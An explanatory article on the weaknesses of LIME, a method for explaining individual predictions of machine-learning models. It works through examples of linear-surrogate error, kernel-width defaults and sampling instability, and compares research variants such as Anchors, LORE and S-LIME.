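# The weaknesses of LIME: linear approximation, unstable results, kernel width and the sampling of sparse text

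## How does LIME produce an explanation?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes one input, such as a film review that a classifier has labelled positive, makes thousands of altered copies, records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple linear formula to those outputs. The user sees the formula's weights as a short list of words, table columns or image regions, each with a number that indicates how far it raised or lowered the model's score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method.

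LIME is model-agnostic, which means that it needs no access to the inside of the model. It sends inputs and reads outputs, so the same code works on a random forest, a neural network or any other type of model. The model being explained is called the black-box model, written f. The simple formula that LIME fits to f's outputs is called the surrogate.

LIME was meant to help people judge when to trust a model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a whole model enough to deploy it. They argued that accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to whether a model should be deployed, because held-out data often share the flaws of the training data. For example, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts,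 but that figure did not show that the classifier had learned to rely on message headers. For one post, LIME listed the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the prediction. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

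### The objective

An explanation of this sort has to be short enough to read and has to match f near the input in question. The 2016 paper writes the compromise as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input, G is a family of candidate surrogates, L measures how badly a surrogate g reproduces f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. The function πₓ defines the neighbourhood by weighting each altered copy by its closeness to x. In the paper, surrogates can also be decision trees or lists of rules, but the experiments use linear models, and so does the software by default.

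The surrogate does not work on the raw input. It works on d interpretable features, on/off variables that a person can understand, such as whether a given word is present. The black-box model may compute on something quite different (a text classifier often converts words into long lists of numbers first), and this does no harm, because each altered copy, or perturbed sample, exists in two forms. One form, z, is a complete input that f can process. The other, z′, is a row of d zeros and ones that records which features of the original survive in it. A linear surrogate then has the form

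g(z′) = β₀ + β₁z′₁ + … + β_d z′_d

where β₀ is the intercept and each other β is the coefficient of one interpretable feature. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over n perturbed samples:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The paper sets the complexity penalty Ω to zero for a surrogate with at most K nonzero coefficients and to infinity for one with more, so the user never sees more than K features.

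That leaves the weight function, or kernel. If D is the distance between a sample and the original, the kernel is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

and ν is the kernel width. A small ν makes the weight drop quickly with distance, and a large ν lets distant samples count almost as much as near ones. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing it. Notation differs between sources, which can trip up anyone who copies a value from one to another. The 2016 paper writes exp(−D²/σ²), so that σ² = 2ν². The software computes the square root of exp(−D²/width²), as the source file *lime tabular* shows, and that equals the expression with ν. The number a user types into the software is therefore ν, not the paper's σ.

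### A five-word review, step by step

A hypothetical black-box model scores how likely a review is to be positive. It starts from 0.50, adds 0.35 if "superb" is present, subtracts 0.25 if "dull" is present and ignores all other words. The review "Superb acting but dull script" therefore scores 0.60. LIME has no access to these rules and has to infer them from the model's scores.

To build the interpretable features for text, LIME first splits the string into words and creates one on/off variable for each distinct word, which gives d = 5 here. By default, a repeated word counts as one feature. If the classifier depends on word order, the user can change a setting so that each position in the text becomes a separate feature, and LIME then masks words instead of deleting them.

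Next, LIME draws the samples. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure as the code implements it. For each sample, LIME draws a number s uniformly between 1 and d, picks s of the d distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. If "good" appears ten times in a document and is picked, all ten instances are deleted. The default is n = 5,000 samples, so for a review of five distinct words, each value of s comes up about 1,000 times. There are only 31 ways to delete at least one of five words, so the same texts recur: about 200 copies that lack only "superb", about 100 that lack exactly "superb" and "dull", and about 1,000 empty strings. The data also includes the unaltered review, as the first row.

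LIME then sends each text to the black-box model and records the predicted probability that the review is positive. This probability is 0.25 without "superb", 0.85 without "dull", and 0.50 without either. LIME uses these probabilities rather than the final label "positive" or "negative". When a classifier has several classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class the user wants explained.

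After that come the weights. For text, D is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and LIME measures it between the sample's row of zeros and ones and the original's row of all ones. With s words gone, the dot product of the two rows is d − s and their lengths are √(d − s) and √d. The distance therefore reduces to

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

so that only the proportion of deleted words matters, and not which words they were. The default width is ν = 0.25. (The text code multiplies the distance by 100 and sets the width to 25, which comes to the same thing.) For the five-word review this gives:

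| Words deleted | Distance D | Weight of each sample | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |

Texts that lack one or two words carry almost four fifths of the total weight. The thousand empty strings count for practically nothing.

LIME then cuts the list down to K features. The software's default is K = 10, so all five words stay, but a longer document requires a selection. The 2016 paper's procedure, K-Lasso, uses the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients that pushes many of them to exactly zero. Loosening the penalty lets features enter one after another. K-Lasso takes K features from that path and refits them by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. According to the software's online documentation,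 *lime package*, K-Lasso is still an option, but the default setting, "auto", chooses between two other methods based on K. If K is 6 or less, LIME uses forward selection, which starts with no features and adds them one at a time. If K is above 6, it fits a surrogate to all d features and keeps the K with the largest absolute coefficients.

The last computation is the fit itself. The default is ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1. The penalty pulls every coefficient slightly towards zero. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words it hardly matters, and Mardaoui and Garreau set λ to zero in their mathematical analysis for that reason. (They also leave out feature selection, so their theorems describe the surrogate with all d features.)

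For the toy review, the fit returns an intercept of 0.50, +0.35 for "superb", −0.25 for "dull" and zero for the other three words, all to within about 0.001. These values match the formula for f, which was easy to recover because it is a sum of separate contributions from words. A surrogate may fit much worse when f is more complicated.

The software sorts the features by the absolute size of their coefficients, draws them as a bar chart and highlights the words in the text. A coefficient of +0.35 for "superb" means that, among altered copies of this review whose other words are the same, those that keep "superb" score 0.35 higher than those that lack it. A negative coefficient means that keeping the word lowers the score. The surrogate's prediction for the original review is the intercept plus the coefficients of all the words present, or 0.50 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.60. The coefficients apply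 only to this review, and a different text needs new samples and a new fit.

### What changes for tables

LIME alters a row of a table by replacing values with other plausible ones. It doesn't delete a value, such as a person's age in a loan application, because most models can't make a prediction when a value is missing. To choose the replacements, LIME needs the training data or at least summary statistics of them, which the text version doesn't need.

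Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe LIME's default procedure in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME divides every numerical column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training values. To create a new sample, it draws one of the four quartiles for each column separately, then draws a number from a normal distribution cut off at that quartile's edges. The black-box model receives these numbers, while the surrogate receives only a 1 for each column where the drawn quartile matches the original's and a 0 where it does not. If the applicant is 41 and the third quartile of age runs from 38 to 52, an age of 47 counts as a match and an age of 37 does not, although 37 is closer to 41. For a column of categories, such as occupation, LIME draws a category and records whether it matches the original's.

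In their theory, Garreau and von Luxburg assume that LIME draws the four quartiles with equal probability, but LIME's code draws each one as often as it occurs in the training data. These probabilities are nearly the same, except in columns where many rows share one value.

The 0/1 coding also affects how to read the result. If LIME displays "38 < age ≤ 52" with a coefficient of +0.10, the surrogate scores samples with an age in that range 0.10 higher than samples with an age outside it. The user cannot infer from this coefficient whether a higher age would raise the score, because the surrogate treats ages below and above the range the same.

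For tables, D is the Euclidean distance between the rows of zeros and ones, so a sample that differs from the original in m features is at distance √m. Both the documentation and the source file give the default width as 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. The kernel then gives a weight of exp(−m/(1.125d)), which falls from 1 for a perfect match to 0.41 for a sample that matches in no feature, whatever the number of columns. The text kernel falls much more steeply, almost to zero.

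Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as 0.75d, without the square root. For a table with 16 columns, that would mean a width of 12 instead of the 3 the software uses. They also measure distance between the actual numbers, whereas the software measures it between the 0/1 rows. They mention this second change and regard their version as a smoothed form of the original.

Images get a treatment much like that of text. The interpretable features are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and LIME greys a patch out where it would delete a word. The main defaults are these:

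| Setting | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples n | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Features shown K | 10 | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) |
| Distance D | cosine | Euclidean | cosine |
| Kernel width ν | 0.25 (25 in the code) | 0.75√d | 0.25 |
| Surrogate | ridge regression | ridge regression | ridge regression |

LIME spends most of its running time querying f, so its speed depends on n and on how fast the black-box model is, not on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

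### Fidelity and two kinds of instability

An explanation has local fidelity if the surrogate closely matches the black-box model near the explained input, even if it differs elsewhere. A feature that is important across the whole dataset may be irrelevant for one input, and the reverse also happens.

The software returns two numbers for judging fidelity. One is R², the share of the variation in the black-box model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 means a perfect fit. The other is the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which the user can compare with f's. In the toy review, R² is almost 1 and both predictions are 0.60.

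Complaints about "stability" can refer to different problems. Knab and colleagues count any large variation in explanations as a stability problem, whether it results from repeated runs, sampling, minor changes in the input or changes in the underlying model. Two of these matter most for LIME, and they have different causes.

Run-to-run instability means that repeated runs give different explanations of the same input, with the same model and settings, because LIME draws its samples at random. For example, "superb" might receive +0.35 on Monday and +0.20 on Tuesday. A user can get the same explanation each time by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, but only because every run then reuses the same samples.

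Input sensitivity means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the explanation. For example, replacing "script" with "plot" might halve the coefficient of "superb". This sensitivity can persist even with unlimited samples. The black-box model itself may be the cause, since a model that reacts sharply to a trivial edit will have different explanations before and after the edit.

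## What does a linear surrogate miss?

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues conceded two limits of LIME. First, a black-box model may be highly non-linear even close to the explained input, and then there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. A better surrogate can help with this problem. Second, the interpretable features may be unable to represent what the model responds to. Suppose an image classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME's image features record which patches it has greyed out, and greying out one patch leaves the rest sepia. Because the tint doesn't belong to any particular patch, no surrogate that uses these features can represent it, whether linear or not.

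### Two words, four combinations

With on/off features, a model is non-linear when the effect of one word depends on whether another is present. In a two-word example, z₁ and z₂ are 1 when the first and second word are present and 0 otherwise, and a least-squares fit weights the four combinations equally.

Suppose f is 1 only when both words are present. Its average is 0.5 over the two combinations that contain the first word and 0 over the two that lack it, so the first word's coefficient is 0.5. The second word gets the same, and the surrogate is

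g = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂

For the original text, which contains both words, g predicts 0.75 where f is 1.

Now suppose f is 1 only when exactly one of the two words is present. The average of f is 0.5 with or without the first word, and the same holds for the second. Both coefficients are therefore 0, although the two words fully determine f. The table adds a third model, in which either word is enough to make f equal 1.

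| Words present | Both needed: f | g | Exactly one: f | g | Either enough: f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One of the two | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.25 |

A linear surrogate has the same coefficients, +0.5 and +0.5, whether the model requires both words or at least one of them. Only the intercept differs, and the bar chart leaves it out, so a user can't tell from the chart whether deleting one of the words would flip the prediction.

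All three cases are functions of two on/off variables, and any such function has the form a + bz₁ + cz₂ + ez₁z₂. A linear surrogate can't represent the last term, the interaction. The best linear fit to z₁z₂ is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂, so LIME adds half of e to each word's coefficient and misses every combination by a quarter of e. For "exactly one", b and c are 1 and e is −2, so both coefficients come out as zero.

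The pattern also holds for documents with more than two words. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the text coefficients for a model that outputs 1 when all of p chosen words are present. For a long document and a very wide kernel, their approximations give each of those words about 6/((p+1)(p+2)), which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each word of a pair and 0.3 for each of three. The exact zeros of the "exactly one" model hold less generally, because they depend on equal weights. Both coefficients turn negative when texts with both words outweigh texts with neither, as they do under LIME's default text kernel. Near the original text, the negative signs are correct, since deleting either word raises the score from 0 to 1. But the surrogate predicts a further rise when the other word is deleted too, whereas f falls back to 0.

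Negation is a common example of an interaction in text. Suppose a sentiment model scores a sentence 0.5 without "not" and "bad", 0.5 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.8 with "not bad". The equal-weight fit gives "not" a coefficient of +0.35 and "bad" −0.05. If the same model scores "good" 0.9 and "not good" 0.2, then "not" gets −0.35 in a sentence with "not good". Each coefficient for "not" is a fair average for its own sentence, but neither shows that "not" reverses the effect of the word after it.

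In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) showed the same thing with an LSTM (a neural network that reads text in sequence) trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. LIME's explanation of a sentence containing "not bad" gave "not" a positive influence. A reader who applied that explanation to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive there too.

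### Why tables bring an error even when f is linear

A linear surrogate reproduces a linear black-box model exactly for text whose words contribute separately, as with the five-word review above, but usually not for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model f, the surrogate's prediction at the explained input converges, as the number of samples grows, to a value that generally differs from f's. Taking more samples therefore makes the prediction less variable but doesn't remove this error.

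The error arises because LIME cuts columns into ranges. The surrogate is constant across each range, so it can't follow the slope of f inside it. When f is linear, the formula in the proof means that the surrogate's prediction for the original equals f evaluated at the weighted average of the samples in the original's ranges. Suppose a model scores applicants by dividing their age by 100, so a 41-year-old gets 0.41. If the samples in the range from 38 to 52 have a weighted average age of 44, the surrogate predicts 0.44, whatever n is. The error vanishes only when the input equals those averages or when errors in different columns cancel.

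Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, a model with ten columns of which eight do nothing. Over 100 repetitions the errors clustered around the value from the theory, away from zero. LIME did find the right columns: the other eight had coefficients near zero. But the two that matter got about 11.4 and −4.1, although f depends on them equally strongly, and the authors advise against reading much into the size of coefficients. (At one particular kernel width a relevant column can even drop out altogether, which is a matter for the section on that setting.)

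Their version of LIME measures distance differently from the software, but the argument about ranges still applies to the software because the default kernel treats all values within a range the same. Two applicants aged 39 and 51 whose other columns also fall in the same ranges get the same surrogate, up to sampling noise, although the model above gives them scores that differ by 0.12.

The loss can be large even when the black-box model f is linear. Suppose f equals the value of a single normally distributed column, and all samples have equal weight. The 0/1 variable then accounts for about 4% of the variance of f if the explained value lies in one of the two middle quartiles, and 54% if it lies in an outer quartile. A poor fit on tabular data is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the black-box model is non-linear.

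### Linear in the features, additive over models

Mardaoui and Garreau describe LIME's explanations as "linear in f", which is easy to confuse with the linearity of the surrogate. They mean that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations:

β(f + h) = β(f) + β(h)

With the samples and weights fixed, weighted least squares computes each coefficient as a fixed linear combination of the black-box model's outputs, so adding two models' outputs adds their coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau illustrated this with two random forests. LIME's coefficients for the summed model matched the sum of the separate coefficients, up to sampling noise.

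Additivity holds however non-linear the models are. "Exactly one" equals the first word's indicator plus the second's, minus twice "both needed". Under equal weights, the coefficients of these three models are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so each word's coefficient for "exactly one" is 1 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The additive rule correctly predicts what LIME will display, but the result is still useless here. Additivity helps theorists analyse LIME (a random forest is an average of trees, so they can study one tree at a time), but it doesn't make the explanations more faithful to the model.

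It also has two practical limits. If LIME picks a different set of K words for each model, the displayed coefficients no longer add up. Many classifiers also sum contributions and then squash the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and LIME explains that probability, which is no longer a sum of the contributions.

### Rules instead of weights

One remedy for weights that can't express "both needed" is to return a rule instead. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, took this approach two years later in Anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input satisfies and that nearly fixes the prediction. Among perturbed samples that meet these conditions, the share that the black-box model gives the same label as the original input must be at least τ, which they set to 0.95. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". The algorithm starts with an empty rule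 and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most promising candidates, drawing more samples when there are too few to separate them. It accepts a rule once the samples show with enough confidence that the rule meets τ. Among accepted rules, it chooses the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of perturbed samples to which the rule applies.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" tested whether explanations let someone predict the model on new inputs. On three tabular datasets (income, recidivism and loans) with three models each, simulated users were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time when they applied anchors, and 65.7% to 81.0% of the time when they applied every LIME explanation to every test row. When the LIME users could abstain, with a threshold tuned on the test data to match the anchors' precision, neither method had consistently higher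 coverage.

A study with 26 students gave mostly the same result. After one explanation on the income data, the students' predictions had a precision of 100% with an anchor and 68.3% with LIME, and each prediction took 13 seconds with an anchor and 28.5 with LIME. On the recidivism data, anchors and LIME were nearly equal after one explanation (97.8% and 98.1%), and after two explanations on the income data, LIME was slightly ahead. Students also made predictions far more often with LIME. On the income data, they did so for 89% of cases after one explanation, compared with 43% with an anchor.

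Non-linearity probably explains less of this loss than it seems to. One of the three simulated models was a logistic regression, which is linear apart from its final squashing function, and naive LIME users still scored only 77% to 81% on it. For the neural network, the range was 66% to 80%. Much of the loss comes from applying a local explanation to inputs far from the one it describes. A rule prevents this because its conditions define where it holds.

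Anchor rules can become very specific close to the decision boundary. For an income prediction with a probability of 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions and applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues say that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such a case. Anchors also don't show how much each condition matters.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which replaces the linear surrogate with a small decision tree. LORE explains yes/no decisions on tabular data. Guidotti and colleagues object that LIME's random neighbourhood ignores how the outcomes are distributed, and that its linear fit may therefore mischaracterise the decision. LORE builds its neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate rows over ten generations, aiming for half the rows from each outcome.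 The explained row's path through the tree becomes the rule, and paths to the other outcome become counterfactuals, which are changes that would reverse the decision. Unlike a list of weights, these rules and counterfactuals show which conditions must hold together and which are alternatives. In the paper's example, a bank's model refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. The rule for the refusal is age at most 25, no job and an amount above 5,000. The model would grant the loan if the applicant either was over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or worked as a clerk and owned a car.

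In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), the group behind LORE judges LIME's output harder to follow than the rules produced by LORE or Anchors. This is a competitor's opinion, but the students' response times in the Anchors study also suggest that rules are easier to follow.

### Curved surrogates

Others have kept LIME's procedure and replaced only the linear surrogate. The smallest change is to use a quadratic one. Squared terms add nothing for on/off features, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so any improvement has to come from the products of pairs. These products would let the surrogate fit all three two-word models exactly. They add d(d−1)/2 coefficients for a review of d distinct words, or 435 when d = 30, and the surrogate still could not fit a condition on three words exactly.

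*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which changes LIME in two ways. It replaces the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines, which are straight pieces joined at bends whose positions are set during fitting. It also samples from a ball around the input, whereas LIME samples widely and reweights. This sampling comes from LEMON, a 2023 variant that keeps the linear surrogate, so comparing HF-LIME with LEMON rather than LIME isolates the effect of the splines.

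Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON on five tabular datasets with 9 to 32 columns, using three black-box models (naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network) and six kernel widths. For each explanation, they measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between surrogate and black-box probabilities on 50,000 fresh samples near the input. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% below LIME's and 32% below LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

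The results vary a good deal around these averages. For the random forest on the diabetes data, at the narrowest width, the spline clearly helped, with errors of 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. For the neural network on the same data, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.242, 0.145 and 0.139, so the spline made little difference. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in two of the 90 settings, both with the neural network.

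Some of the LIME figures are reason to doubt the larger headline number. On the breast-cancer data with the neural network, LIME's RMSE reached 0.985 at its default width. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An error this high suggests that the test samples came from a different region or scale than the one LIME had fitted, and such a mismatch is weak evidence about the limits of a linear surrogate. The 32% is the better estimate of the effect of linearity on these datasets.

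In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples, convert it into a small neural network with the same structure, and replace each yes/no split with a gradual transition. They then adjust all the splits together to reduce the weighted error. Their black-box model was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives R², their measure of fidelity, for three surrogates, and the similarity of explanations across repeated runs (1 means identical in direction) for two of them.

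| Dataset | R², linear | R², plain tree | R², neural tree | Run similarity, linear | Run similarity, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
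| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

On six of the eight datasets, the linear surrogate explained at most slightly more than half of the variation. On California Housing it explained less than a third, while a tree explained nearly all of it. This is good evidence that the 2016 concession describes a common situation. On Diabetes and Ames Housing, however, the linear surrogate did well and beat the plain tree by a wide margin, and on Ames Housing it also beat the neural tree. A tree has to approximate a slope with steps, so it is poorly suited to a model that is close to linear.

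The neural tree's explanations also vary more from run to run, most visibly on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the variation reflects the tree's greater expressive power and may help a user find a more faithful explanation. That reading is generous, because a user who runs LIME once gets only one of the varying explanations and cannot know which.

### Is it enough to report the fit?

Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2016, noting that LIME can estimate the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and show the estimate to the user. They added that this estimate could also guide the choice between surrogate families, but left that for later work because linear explanations had worked well in their experiments. The results on Ames Housing and California Housing support choosing the surrogate family case by case.

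A low R² can warn users not to trust the coefficients, but it leaves them without an explanation. The warning is clearest for "exactly one", where R² is 0 under equal weights. "Both needed" and "either enough" each have an R² of 0.67 and identical coefficients, so users can tell that the linear model misses something, but not what. R² also covers all the features at once. In a long review where thirty words contribute separately and two interact, R² can be high even though the coefficients of those two words are misleading. For tables, a low R² may result solely from splitting the features into ranges.

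Replacing the linear surrogate helps that user but makes the explanation harder to read. A spline's bends are harder to scan than ten signed numbers, and HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the pieces that involve a feature into a single contribution, which hides the curvature that improved the fit. Shrestha and colleagues state that the spline is about as interpretable as a linear regression, but their experiments measure only error. The neural tree has a similar problem. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a user can still trace a path from root to leaf, but with soft splits an input goes partly down both branches. At their setting, before the final adjustment, a value 0.3 above a threshold produces a signal of 0.29, where a hard split would produce 1. The path that the user reads therefore only approximates the surrogate, which itself approximates the black-box model. Of the alternatives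 here, only anchors were tested on people.

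## Why do repeated runs give different explanations?

Repeated runs of LIME give different explanations because each run draws new random samples, including the nearby ones that most influence the fit. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that the kernel gives distant samples little weight, so f's behaviour there hardly affects the fit. But the weights also add some noise, because a fit that relies mostly on part of its data behaves like a fit to fewer samples. For the five-word review, the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σπ)²/Σπ², gives about 2,900 for 5,000 samples.

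### How random samples turn into different lists

A surrogate's coefficients are estimates, and their noise depends on how badly the surrogate fits. For the five-word review, a linear formula fits f exactly, so every run returns practically the same coefficients. When the surrogate makes errors, each coefficient depends on which errors happen to be in the sample. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, derived an approximation for the variance of one coefficient:

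Var(β) ≈ 4s² / (π̄n)

Here s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error and π̄ is the average weight of a sample. The formula assumes that each feature is present in half the samples. In the "both needed" example, where f is 1 only if two words are present, the surrogate is off by 0.25 on every combination, so s² is 0.0625. If every sample has weight 1, the two coefficients of 0.5 each have a standard deviation of 0.016 at 1,000 samples and 0.007 at 5,000. Non-linearity therefore causes run-to-run noise as well as poor fidelity. When Slack and colleagues reran LIME 1,000 times on toy models, the coefficients varied more for the non-linear model than for the linear one, and more with 25 samples than with 250.

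Noise of 0.007 would rarely mislead someone who reads the coefficients as rough values, but it matters more for feature selection. Suppose an explanation shows ten words, and the words ranked tenth and eleventh in a review have true coefficients of 0.031 and 0.030. One run may list the first word and the next run the second, and the user can't tell from either list that the two were nearly tied.

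Selection can be unstable even when the final fit has no noise. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, showed this with y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, using independent, normally distributed features. They drew 1,000 samples and let the Lasso add the features one at a time. In about 20% of runs, x₃ entered before x₂, so an explanation limited to two features (K = 2) would show x₃ and leave out x₂. The Lasso compares x₂ with x₃ while much of y is still unexplained, and the unexplained part acts as noise in the comparison.

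Zhou and colleagues' main demonstration uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 cases with 30 features each. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to separate benign from malignant cases, with about 95% accuracy, and ran LIME 100 times on one test case. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

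They then repeated LIME 20 times on a test case and compared the runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top feature alone, the average over all pairs of runs was 0.61. The top two features were always the same pair, so 0.61 means one of them ranked first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

These settings are harsher than LIME's defaults. By default, the software draws 5,000 samples for tabular data instead of 1,000, and it uses forward selection instead of the Lasso when K is 5. The case was also worse than average. Over 50 test cases, the index averaged 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five.

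### Would the leading feature lead again?

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME), draws more samples until each choice of feature is likely to hold up in a new run. At each step, the Lasso looks at the residuals r, the part of f's outputs that the surrogate doesn't yet explain, and adds the feature that correlates most strongly with them. For the two leading candidates, i and j, it compares

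ĉ₁ = (1/n) Σ rₜxₜᵢ and ĉ₂ = (1/n) Σ rₜxₜⱼ

where t runs over the samples. Suppose that both are positive and ĉ₁ is larger. (If a correlation is negative, flipping the feature's sign makes it positive.) S-LIME tests whether n new samples would give the same order.

The gap Δ̂ = ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ is an average of n terms of the form rₜ(xₜᵢ − xₜⱼ). If one such term has variance v, the central limit theorem makes Δ̂ approximately normal around the true gap, with variance v/n. A second run would give a gap Δ̂* with the same variance. The difference between the two gaps then has variance 2v/n, because both are noisy. Given the gap from the first run, the approximation for the second is

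Δ̂* ~ N(Δ̂, 2v/n)

The order survives with probability of at least 1 − α if

Δ̂ > Z_α √(2v/n)

where Z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.05 it is 1.645. Dividing the observed gap by √(2v/n) gives a score, Z_p, and the feature passes if Z_p is above Z_α. If Δ̂ and v stay the same, Z_p grows with the square root of n, so the sample size needed to pass is

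n′ = n (Z_α / Z_p)²

If n is 1,000 and Z_p is 0.8, a new run would have a 21% chance of reversing the order. Reducing this to 5% takes 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200 samples. If Z_p were 0.2, it would take about 68,000. S-LIME draws the larger sample, restarts the selection and continues until all K choices pass or the sample size reaches a cap, n_max.

If two features are exactly tied, no sample size is large enough to separate them reliably. The true gap is zero, so the observed gap shrinks as fast as the noise does, and Z_p is as likely to be low with a million samples as with a thousand. About 2% of samples would pass the test by luck, with either feature in the lead. Otherwise, the algorithm increases the sample size to n_max and makes a final selection without testing. Showing the two features as tied would be more informative, but S-LIME returns an ordinary list of K features.

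The table gives Zhou and colleagues' average Jaccard index over 50 test cases with 20 runs each. The sepsis model is a recurrent neural network that reads 24 hours of hospital records, which gives LIME 600 features.

| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
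| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME improved every figure, but it was allowed up to 10,000 samples on the breast cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data, while LIME had 1,000 per run. The results also depend on the black-box model. On one breast cancer case with a support vector machine, LIME's index for the top five was only 0.18, and S-LIME raised it to 0.67 with a cap of 100,000 samples.

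*ITL-LIME* (2025), which proposes a competing method, independently compared LIME with S-LIME. The Jaccard index was 0.79 for LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME in one setting, and 0.87 and 0.99 in another.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on synthetic data for which they knew which features determined each label. They generated points with eight features and used a decision tree to divide them into six regions, or leaves. Within each leaf, a linear rule set the label using three of the eight features, and these three differed between leaves. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on these data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each leaf, selecting three features per run.

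LIME mostly selected the first three features, which the tree uses to split the data. It often did so in place of the locally active features, especially in leaves 3 to 5 of the random forest. In this set-up, LIME drew its samples from a normal distribution around the point with the same spread as the training data, so many of them probably landed in other leaves. More samples from the same distribution would only have made LIME select the splitting features more consistently.

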